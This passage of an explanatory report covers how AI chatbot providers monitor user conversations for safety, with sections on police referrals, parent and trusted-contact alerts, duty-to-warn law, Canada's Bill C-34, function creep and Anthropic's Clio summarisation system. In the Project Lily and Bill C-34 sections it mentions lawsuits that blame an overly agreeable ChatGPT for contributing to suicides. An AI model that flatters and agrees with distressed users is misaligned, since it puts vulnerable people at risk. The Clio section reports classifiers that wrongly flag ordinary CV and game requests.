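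OpenAI may not know the outcomes of its referrals. The police don't necessarily tell a company whether they visited someone, and a visit that ends without an arrest could mean that the user was harmless or that the visit helped. A useful report would therefore need several categories, such as referrals that led to an arrest, medical or other support, no action, or no reply from the police. It could separately count the referrals that OpenAI later judged mistaken. It could also count the cases that reviewers considered and decided not to report, because a count of referrals alone would omit the June 2025 decision.

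OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. OpenAI says the report will explain how it detects and investigates threats and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not yet specified which data.

In the same announcement, OpenAI described responses that don't involve outsiders. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also become more cautious about information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs. These steps still depend on monitoring, but a mistake would interrupt the user's chat rather than send the police to their home. They can't fully replace referrals, because they may hinder an attacker without alerting anyone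 else to the danger.

### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

A provider can also tell someone who knows the user. If OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, the company may email, text or send a push notification to a parent with a linked account. It shares only what the parent needs to help keep the teenager safe.

In July 2026, OpenAI extended these alerts to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. It is also working on alerts for when it pauses an account because the teenager repeatedly discussed violence.

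OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would introduce a "trusted contact" feature for adults. Users can choose somebody to be notified when they may need additional support. OpenAI didn't specify then what the contact would learn, or whether it would consult the user before each alert.

| | Parent with a linked account | Contact chosen by an adult | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recipient? | The family, by linking accounts | The user | OpenAI |
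| What prompts the disclosure? | Possible acute distress, or an account closed over violence | A sign that the user may need support | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| What does the recipient learn? | What they need to support the teenager, without the chats | That the user may need support, with further details unspecified in April | Presumably enough to find the user and assess the threat |
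| Who decides that an alert is needed? | OpenAI's systems and reviewers | Presumably OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What can the recipient do? | Talk to the teenager, get help, change settings | Call or visit | Question, search or arrest |

Contextual integrity explains why the named contact is different from a stranger, even if both receive the same words. "She may need support tonight" is ordinary information between close friends. If OpenAI sent it to a neighbour the user hardly knew, the sender, subject and type of information would be the same, but no norm would entitle the neighbour to it. The user creates a norm of her own when she names a friend. She chooses the recipient and sets the transmission principle, which is that OpenAI may tell the friend if the user seems to be in trouble.

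Naming an emergency contact is much more specific consent than accepting a privacy policy. OpenAI's policy tells users that it may share data with authorities on various grounds, whereas a user who names her sister knows who will be told and roughly why. She also decides in advance, when she is probably calmer than she will be when the alert goes out. Hospitals ask patients for an emergency contact for similar reasons.

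Her permission is also narrow. If OpenAI sent the sister a transcript, that would change the type of information shared. If it used the contact to warn people about violence, that would change the transmission principle, because the user agreed to an offer of support, not an accusation. Telling the police is different because the user didn't choose them, they learn about a suspected danger to others, and they have powers that no friend has.

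A friend may also be a better reviewer than a stranger. She might know that the user writes thrillers, or that the same thing happened last winter and a phone call helped. But a contact can be the wrong person to tell, because friendships end and a controlling partner might insist on being named. Providers could reduce these problems by reminding users who their contact is and letting them quietly choose someone else. A contact is also a weak safeguard for third parties, because a loyal friend might protect the user at their expense.

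The parent's position lies between the two. Teenagers don't choose their parents, but parents have a recognised responsibility for a child's safety, which supports alerting them without the child's agreement each time. Relatives may also be in danger themselves, as the deaths of the mother and stepbrother at Tumbler Ridge show. But teenagers may tell a chatbot about a problem because they can't tell their parents. Even if an alert quotes nothing, parents will ask what the teenager wrote, and if a parent is the problem, the alert could make things worse. OpenAI says only that parents "may" be notified, which leaves its reviewers some discretion, but a reviewer can't know that a father is abusive unless the chats mention it.

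The July extension also changes what an alert means. OpenAI alerts a parent to distress so that they can help, but when it reports that it has closed an account over violence, it is telling the parent that their child has done something wrong. Reviewers may therefore need stronger evidence for an alert about a ban, although the child can at least appeal the ban.

Little research shows whether such alerts work. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had built few of the protections they had proposed and evaluated even fewer. Saha and colleagues cite earlier work that found restrictive parental oversight undermines young people's autonomy and trust, which favours alerting parents without giving them access to chats. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about a third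 of risky conversations between young people and AI, so the absence of an alert doesn't show that a child is safe.

### The therapist's duty to warn

People who want more reporting compare providers to therapists. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her.

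The court accepted that people ordinarily have no duty to warn others about a third person, but it made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. Other American states have since adopted different versions of the rule, and some permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

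A patient seeks treatment from a particular therapist, who can respond to a threat with more frequent sessions or a hospital admission as well as a warning. The employee who reads a flagged chat has never spoken to the user and can't treat them. Still, people who use ChatGPT for mental health support may expect the confidentiality a therapist would offer. If they appeal to that norm, they also have to accept its exception for serious danger.

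*Tarasoff* also relies on professional standards. A court can ask other psychologists what a competent colleague would have concluded. OpenAI trains its reviewers on its own policies and consults behavioural experts, but chat reviewing is not an established profession with standards a court could use to judge a mistake. The court would have to accept the company's own standard or create one after the harm had occurred.

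Unlike a therapist, a provider has the user's exact words, perhaps from months of chats, and the time of every message. But it can't see the user's face, and it may not know who "my colleague" is, so it may be unable to warn the person in danger. A therapist who hears something alarming can ask what the patient meant. The chatbot could ask too, but the reviewer usually sees the conversation only after it has ended.

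The greatest difficulty is scale. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and already listens to all of them, so the duty in *Tarasoff* doesn't require any new surveillance. If courts held AI providers responsible for every threat they should have noticed, providers would have a reason to examine everyone more closely and keep more data, whereas liability only for what they actually knew would give them a reason to look less. A duty limited to cases that human reviewers had already judged seriously dangerous would avoid much of the incentive to monitor more and keep more data. It might have covered Tumbler Ridge, where several reviewers had reached that judgement, without requiring OpenAI to read anything more. But it could lead companies to employ fewer reviewers or to discourage reviewers from writing down their concerns.

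In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did tell the police. Officers met the man, misjudged him and released him, and the person who most needed the information never received it. A provider that refers a case to the police and does nothing more could repeat this failure.

### Canada's Bill C-34

According to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, suggested in May 2026 that Parliament might consider what legal duty organisations should have to disclose risks to the authorities. He and three provincial commissioners had just found that OpenAI broke Canadian privacy laws when it trained ChatGPT, but he called the duty to disclose a separate issue.

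The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an online safety bill that the government introduced on 10 June, would apply to publicly available chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and then direct the user to a suitable crisis service with a human available at that moment. Regulations could require further measures.

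The bill, as introduced, does not include notifying the police among chatbot operators' duties. Operators would have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and disclose how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. OpenAI could therefore have made the same decision about the Tumbler Ridge account under this bill, but the regulator would have known its criteria.

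The disclosure rules cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This category is broader than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk because the violence need not be imminent. It determines only which notifications and criteria an operator must describe, but regulators could later use the same wording as a threshold for reporting.

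Operators would publish these disclosures without the circumstances of police notifications or any other details about them that could prejudice an investigation. The public would normally learn how many notifications there were and which agencies were involved, which is more than OpenAI has released so far. The bill doesn't specifically require operators to disclose outcomes or wrongful reports, though regulations could add this.

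Bill C-34 is less clear about monitoring. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* explains that the bill wouldn't require operators to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses a violent intention unless something checks what every user writes. An operator could comply fairly privately if the model that writes the reply also recognised the crisis, with no flag stored and no person reading the conversation, but the bill doesn't require that design.

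The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the justice minister's statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. The search protection limits intrusion by the state, so a company's voluntary report may not engage it directly. A law that required companies to report their users would raise a much stronger search concern, because the companies would then be collecting evidence for the state.

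By early November the bill had reached the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Even if the bill passes quickly, it may have little effect for years. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that most details depend on regulations not yet proposed, and the government expects setting up the regulator to take about 18 months.

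Safety advocates mostly want the bill to go further. In paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada calls the bill an important first step if the regulations are good. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants Ottawa to address chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which could be dangerous for people with delusions. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the commentator arcanistzed objects that the bill doesn't clearly define when an operator's measures are adequate and may miss AI devices that people use without a website or app.

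Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects mainly to another part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which could force millions of Canadians to verify their ages before the regulator has decided which services to exempt. But the complaint that ministers have left dozens of key issues to later regulations also applies to chatbots. The power to require further measures when a user expresses a violent intention seems broad enough to include a duty to notify the police. If so, the government could introduce the bill's most serious intrusion on privacy by regulation, without a separate vote in Parliament.

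## How does data gathered for safety come to serve other purposes?

A provider can put its safety records to a new use far more easily than a government can change a law, sometimes just by editing a help page. Police, courts and future owners of the company may also use the records. A user who accepts monitoring for planned violence may still object if the same records help sell advertisements or appear in a lawsuit.

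Function creep occurs when a system or its data comes to serve purposes other than the one that justified it, without a new justification. Critics often apply the term to any reuse they dislike, so it needs a stricter definition to be useful for judging specific cases.

### What counts as function creep

Hundreds of publications use the term "function creep" every year, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself until *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021). Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...".

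A system's "proper activity" is what it is for, and a change is transformative if it makes that activity different in kind. A provider that checks messages for threats transforms its system if it uses the same classifier to find users who criticise the company, but not if it just checks twice as many messages for threats. A transformative change is imperceptible when it looks like a small extension of what came before, so that nobody stops to debate it.

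Function creep differs from ordinary innovation in that it lacks debate. In a longer abstract of the paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, Koops says function creep causes concern partly because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion. A provider that announces a new use, explains what will change and defends it in public is therefore not engaging in function creep, even if its decision is bad.

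Other writers define function creep more broadly. The Dutch publication *Function creep and privacy* includes any process that adds new functions to a system built for other purposes, or that links data held for one function to a system with a different function. This definition is easier to apply because nobody has to judge whether a change was noticeable, but it would group openly announced, well-argued reforms with hidden changes.

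An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues that function creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, though writers treat it as an exception. Companies value these systems partly because they can find new functions for them. If that is right, a provider can hardly call a later use of its safety data unforeseeable, and it should name the likely uses before it starts collecting. But it is still necessary to distinguish transformative changes from trivial ones.

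Koops's definition also does not determine whether a new use is acceptable, but contextual integrity provides a test for that. The two tests give different results in several of the cases below.

### How one chat acquires several uses

Suppose a reviewer dismisses the 2 a.m. message about the humiliating colleague, and the chat stays in the user's history. The provider may be the first to reuse it, since all five providers that Christakis compared train their models on consumer chats by default. Users can opt out, but with at least two of the providers, clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button once overrides that choice for the whole conversation.

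Advertising is another possible use. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis found that OpenAI personalises these advertisements by default. If the user leaves both personalisation and ChatGPT's memory feature on, OpenAI uses past chats and stored memories to select the advertisements.

An outsider may also compel access to the chat. If the colleague later sues the user for harassment, the colleague's lawyer could demand it as evidence, and police investigating a real assault could seek a warrant for it. If the provider is sold or goes bankrupt, the chat may pass to a new owner. Thieves could also steal it, but that would be a security failure rather than function creep, because theft doesn't change what the provider's system is for.

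Safety monitoring gives a provider a reason to keep chats, which makes more of them available for other purposes. A provider that flags 10,000 chats a day holds about 300,000 flagged chats at any time if it keeps each for 30 days, but 7.3 million if it keeps each for two years, the limit Anthropic sets for flagged chats. With the longer period, someone who demands the provider's records can reach about 24 times as many flagged chats, most of which may be false alarms.

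Many people would object to at least some of these uses. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health-related information. Fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising.

Five recent cases show how far these routes involve safety data in practice.

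| Case | Who found the new use? | How is the data related to safety? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's age label | The provider | OpenAI created it for safety |
| Project Lily | The provider | Neither collected nor kept for safety |
| Government requests | Police and other agencies | Mostly kept alongside safety data |
| The *New York Times* case | Publishers, through a court | Neither collected nor kept for safety |
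| The Character.AI sale | The company in bankruptcy and its buyer | Mostly kept alongside safety data |

"Kept alongside" means the provider holds the records to run its service, and its safety systems also examine some of them or delay their deletion.

### The age label

When OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, it said it wanted to apply "the right experience and safeguards" to teenagers. It now also uses the predictions to decide who sees advertisements, showing none in accounts it predicts belong to someone under 18.

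This protects children, but it also gives the label a commercial function. OpenAI began testing advertising only weeks after it launched age prediction, and the label separates users who can be shown ads from those who can't. The system had some connection to commercial plans even before the advertising test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the launch followed OpenAI's announcement that adults would get access to some restricted content.

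Using age estimates to decide who sees advertisements could weaken the protection they give children. OpenAI loses some revenue each time it mistakes an adult on an ad-supported plan for a teenager, so it has a financial reason to demand stronger evidence before it labels anyone a minor. That would mislabel fewer adults but miss more children. OpenAI's stated policy of defaulting to the teen service when in doubt would have the opposite effect. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how OpenAI balances this policy against the financial incentive.

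OpenAI announced another use on 30 October 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), teen accounts will no longer receive practical information about weapons and security systems, even when there is no sign of violent intent. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI as saying that it is working to apply stricter limits "when we predict someone is under 18", so the restriction will depend on predicted age as well as the age people give.

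The label began mainly as a way to shield teenagers from harmful material. With the weapons limits, OpenAI will also use it to protect other people from teenagers. An adult misclassified as a teenager may be only mildly irritated to lose violent role play, but a misclassified locksmith who can't get an answer about a security system loses a tool for work.

A new use can therefore change how much evidence the label should require. In the earlier formula, the threshold for treating an account as a minor's is C_a / (C_a + C_m), where C_a is the harm of restricting an adult and C_m is the harm of missing a minor. If C_m is nine times C_a, the threshold is 10%. It would rise to 2/11, or about 18%, if the weapons limits doubled only C_a, but would stay at 10% if they doubled both. A provider that adds functions to a label without re-estimating these harms may be using a threshold that no longer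 suits any of them.

Withholding advertisements is at most a weak case of function creep, because it serves the label's original purpose and OpenAI discloses it. The weapons limits are closer to function creep. To its credit, OpenAI announced them before they took effect, but it presented them as more protection for teenagers and did not discuss the shift towards treating teenagers as a possible source of danger.

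### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox saw leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, which could include whole conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

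Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations can learn a good deal about a user. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a summary of the user's memories appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. OpenAI relies on a model called Privacy Filter to remove identifying details, but warns in its description of the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. For example, a short message about an unusual job in a small town could be difficult for such a filter.

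OpenAI did not collect these chats for safety, and the contractors were not looking for dangerous users, so the project isn't evidence that safety monitoring has spread to model evaluation. It also doesn't fit Koops's definition well, because that definition requires a change in what the system does. OpenAI's policies already allowed contractors to read chats to improve its models, and chatbot companies have long used human ratings in training.

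The main problem was inadequate notice to users. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first and pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. Anthropic told Cox's outlet that it uses human review for people who turn on the relevant setting and removes account identifiers first.

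The project also had a protective purpose. The documents showed contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with users. Several lawsuits blame an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT for contributing to suicides. Fixing this requires someone to judge how the model responds to people in distress, but that doesn't settle whether reviewers need real conversations from users who don't know about the review.

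### Requests from governments

Governments asked OpenAI for user data much more often in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's report on government requests, and the 2026 figures come from its transparency page.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as a name, email address or payment details | 224 | 620 | +177% |
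| Content, such as chats and uploaded files | 75 | 146 | +95% |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 | +180% |

OpenAI does not comply with every request. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. It handed over content from 84 accounts. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users early in 2026, so this was roughly one user in ten million. These totals exclude national security requests, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the same six months.

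OpenAI probably held most of the requested data for ordinary reasons. It needs payment records to charge subscribers and chat histories to let users return to conversations. But it may have kept some chats only because of a safety flag or a ban. A warrant could then require OpenAI to disclose chats that the user had deleted and that it would no longer have without its safety system.

OpenAI gained users, and its own reports may have prompted many of the requests, so the rise doesn't prove that police have begun to treat chatbots as a general source of evidence. If one in 200 of the 126,597 child-abuse reports OpenAI sent in that half-year had led police to ask who owned the account, they would have made about 630 requests, more than the entire non-content total. Such requests would serve the same purpose as the reports. OpenAI could show whether this explains the rise by stating how many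 requests concern accounts it had already reported.

A warrant for one suspect's chats is also a poor example of function creep. Police have searched letters and diaries for centuries, a judge must approve the search, and a defendant can challenge the evidence in court. The process makes the use of private writing against its author explicit, and in that respect it is more accountable than a voluntary referral.

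A demand for every user who had asked about a certain clinic would use the provider's records to find suspects rather than to look up a known one, though its legal form would look much the same. OpenAI's request totals could hide such a change, since one request can cover many accounts. In late 2025, each successful non-content request covered about two accounts on average, so large sweeps were evidently not common then.

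### The *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed.

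OpenAI fought the demand for the sample and complained that the chats came from people with no connection to the lawsuit. The sample was about 1.4% of the 1.4 billion conversations that OpenAI said the *Times* had originally requested. As a party to the case, OpenAI had an interest in presenting the request as an attack on its users. The plaintiffs also had a legitimate interest, because they needed to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles for ordinary users, and only OpenAI had a complete record of the chatbot's answers.

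None of this data had a safety purpose. A court required the deleted chats to be kept, and the plaintiffs wanted to use them to examine copying. The case isn't function creep in Koops's sense either, since lawyers on both sides argued about the users' privacy before the judge decided. Civil courts routinely make companies produce records they created for other reasons.

Contextual integrity supports a stronger complaint. A user who deletes a chat relies on the transmission principle that the provider may hold the information only until the user removes it. The preservation order overrode that condition for a very large number of people who had no part in the dispute. The needs of the lawsuit may have justified the order, but those people had no way to argue their side, and OpenAI's promise to delete their chats could not protect them.

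The same could happen to safety records. A provider may promise to use a threat score only for safety review, but a court could still order it to preserve the score and hand it over if it were relevant to a lawsuit. Victims' families who sue over an attack would have good reason to request such scores, because their lawyers would want to know what the provider had noticed and how it had treated similar users.

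### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI runs chatbots that play companions and fictional characters. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's assets included its users' conversations. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale of those conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

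In early December, a buyer won Character.AI at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running and that user data would transfer with it. It also promised not to transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

Character.AI held the conversations mainly to run its service, and any safety records about the same users are at most a small part of what the buyer would receive. The sale itself would not be function creep if the buyer continued the service unchanged. The risk is that the new owner may want to earn back the purchase price by using the data for advertising or to train other models.

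Under contextual integrity, the sale raises a concern even before then, because the data has a new recipient. People who confided in a companion character may have accepted that Character.AI could read their chats, but they did not choose the new owner. Still, many of them would be upset if the sale excluded their data and they lost a companion they had talked to for years. Letting each adult decide whether to move their chats would respect both those who object to the new owner and those who want to keep their companion.

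To leave children's data out of the sale, Character.AI has to identify children's accounts by an age label, and it will transfer the chats of any child it mislabels as an adult. The label that determines which version of the service a user sees would also determine who owns their conversations. Mislabeling would also be harder to correct after the sale, because a provider can quickly change an account's settings but can't easily retrieve data from another company.

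American bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only if the sale fits the policy or a judge specifically approves it after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. But companies write their own policies and can largely avoid this restriction by allowing transfers in a sale. Christakis found that all five chatbot providers in the comparison promise in some form not to sell user data. Such a promise normally concerns selling data to other businesses for their own use, and users could easily think it covers more than the company intends.

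### Purpose limitation in Europe

Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts reuse. Companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes, a rule lawyers call purpose limitation. They must also hold no more data than they need for those purposes, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

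A company can reuse data for a new purpose if the person consents, or if the reuse is allowed by a law that is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the company to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The article lists five factors to consider, and others may also count. The table applies the five factors to OpenAI's actual use of the age label and to a hypothetical use of a self-harm flag.

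| Factor | Age label used to withhold advertisements | Self-harm flag used to choose advertisements (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both protect minors | Very weak |
| Context of collection | A service that users know adapts to age | A conversation with someone in distress |
| Nature of the data | An age category | Information about health, which has special protection |
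| Consequences for the person | Fewer advertisements | Possible exploitation at a vulnerable moment |
| Safeguards | The user can see the label and may be able to correct it | Removing the name would not help, because the advertisement still reaches the same person |

Withholding advertisements would probably pass, but choosing them based on a self-harm flag would almost certainly fail. The weapons limits are harder to judge. They are fairly closely linked to teen safety and cause modest harm to most users, but an adult may reasonably say that they never expected an age estimate to restrict their work.

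Under the compatibility test, a company can't make an incompatible use lawful just by announcing it, a limit that Koops's definition does not include. Article 13 still requires the company to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, strengthened this duty in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. As Constantin explains, the court held that the duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not a later recipient can identify anyone. OpenAI therefore can't excuse poor notice of Project Lily by pointing out that its contractors see no usernames.

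The test has two weaknesses. The company applies it first, and a regulator may review that assessment only years later. The outcome also depends on how the company described its original purpose. "Safety" could cover protecting a child, defending the company against fraud and avoiding bad publicity. If regulators accept such a broad description as specific enough, very few later uses will count as new.

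### Promises and state laws in America

The United States has no general federal rule that limits data to the purpose it was collected for. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in privacy cases it often relies on a company's own promises. Lawyers can therefore easily protect a company by writing a policy that reserves a wide range of uses from the start, so that a later use is less likely to break a promise.

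Regulators can still enforce a company's promise about data when the promise is specific. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertisements. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty. This is a clearer example of function creep than any of the five AI cases, because Twitter collected the data to protect users and quietly used it to make money. It also suggests that regulators could enforce a chatbot company's promise to use an age estimate or a threat score "only for safety".

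Some states go further, so a user's protection against the same reuse can depend on where they live. California requires a company's use of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. This is close to the European test, but it applies only to companies that are above a certain size or trade substantially in data. Virginia requires companies to get consent before using data in ways that are neither necessary for nor compatible with the purposes they have disclosed.

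### The case for reuse

A strict ban on new uses would have drawbacks. Flagged chats can help a provider train a better classifier, which may then wrongly flag fewer people. Reuse can also make further data collection unnecessary. If OpenAI could not use its age label to keep advertisements away from children, it might build a second age estimate for advertising, and users would be profiled twice instead of once. The GDPR allows for some reuse by treating scientific research, with suitable safeguards, as compatible with the original purpose.

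Outside access can also help users. A chat log could support a defendant's alibi or prove that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm. If providers could always refuse to produce records because they had collected them for another purpose, they could hide evidence of their own failures.

These arguments justify particular uses, and a provider that relies on them should be able to say which use it intends and why. Even when there are good reasons for each use, the combined result can be bad. Koops relates function creep to ratchet effects, where a change is easy to make and hard to undo. Once researchers, advertisers and lawyers all depend on stored chats, each group has a reason to oppose deleting them, even if the safety team no longer needs them.

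Reuse can also damage safety monitoring itself. The user who wrote at 2 a.m. may accept software checking the message for danger, but may stop confiding in the chatbot if the message might also influence advertisements or pass to an unknown buyer. Christakis recommends separate controls and disclosures for safety, analytics and training. A user could then refuse to help improve the product without wondering whether this also affects how the provider responds in an emergency.

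## Can monitoring work with less personal data?

A provider can't sell records it doesn't hold, or be forced to hand them over in court. Several methods let it learn something useful for safety while keeping fewer records or showing them to fewer people, but they differ a good deal in what they can do. A summary of a million chats can reveal a new kind of scam, but to find out which user is about to hurt someone, the provider needs a way to trace chats to accounts.

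### How Clio summarises chats

Anthropic introduced Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", in December 2024. Claude reads a large sample of chats so that analysts don't have to (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024).

Clio first extracts features, which Anthropic calls facets, from each chat. Software counts simple ones, such as the number of messages. For others, Claude answers a question about the chat, such as what the user wanted, and is told to leave out private details. The angry 2 a.m. message might be summarized as "the user described anger at a colleague after a difficult meeting".

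Clio then groups similar chats. It converts each short summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means looks for k central points that make the total squared distance from each embedding to its nearest centre as small as possible:

Σ_i min_j ‖e_i − c_j‖²

Here e_i is the embedding of chat i and c_j is the centre of group j. For each group, Claude reads a sample of summaries and writes a title and description, again without private details. The 2 a.m. message might be in the group titled "Get advice on conflicts at work".

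Clio drops any group with too few chats or too few separate accounts. In a final audit, Claude rates the remaining descriptions for privacy, and Clio removes those that reveal too much. Analysts can then browse the groups, which Clio arranges from broad topics to narrow ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 chats. Clio changes what analysts receive, but it still has to process every chat in its sample, so it doesn't reduce what the provider collects.

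### How well did it do in tests?

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. This result matters more for safety work, although Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material may have lowered the quality of the test chats. Staff also compared 200 real chats with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

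The researchers measured privacy with an automated auditor that scored each text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). Texts that scored 1 or 2 counted as containing private information. In a sample of 5,000 real chats, about 10% of the chats contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. Almost all the group descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored lower.

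This is a large improvement, but the last result is based on few cases. If groups averaged 100 chats, as the researchers assumed in their cost estimate, 5,000 chats would produce only about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The auditor is itself a language model, which classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. However, the researchers had made the private examples by inserting details such as names and addresses, which are the easiest private details to recognise.

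### The enforcement version

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it relaxes the system's protections by skipping the minimum group size and the final audit, and by letting staff link results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that only a few authorised staff can see the results.

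Anthropic's public announcement of *Clio* (2024) explains how staff use groups of chats to find accounts for individual review. They look for group titles that suggest a violation, such as "incite hateful behavior". In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them.

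Enforcement needs looser privacy safeguards than research does. A minimum of 50 accounts would hide a gang that uses ten, and Anthropic has to identify individual accounts to ban them. The audit penalises any text that identifies a specific company, but investigators may need to know which company a scammer is impersonating. The looser version is still less intrusive than reading chats at random, since staff start with titles and open chats only where a title looks suspicious. However, the privacy results above describe the research version, so Anthropic can't rely on them to defend enforcement.

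A provider can correct errors in its safety classifiers without knowing who the users are. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a separate score for how concerning each group of chats was. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

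Neither version is much use against a lone attacker. Clio finds patterns across many chats, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

### How Anthropic uses it now

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, when it published the results of a pilot with outside researchers. According to Anthropic (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions that Claude answered about each chat, and received only group descriptions and counts.

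The pilot also shows how research can lead to enforcement. When a study finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team as standard practice. The results contain no names, but the team can learn from them what to look for and then use the enforcement version to find the accounts.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave a privacy group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the group identified nobody but linked one description to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

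The appendix also warns researchers that Claude's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". If Claude is asked what went wrong in every chat, it will find a fault even in ordinary ones. Safety staff should be equally careful, because a group with an alarming title may contain mostly harmless conversations.

### Recovering a diagnosis from a summary

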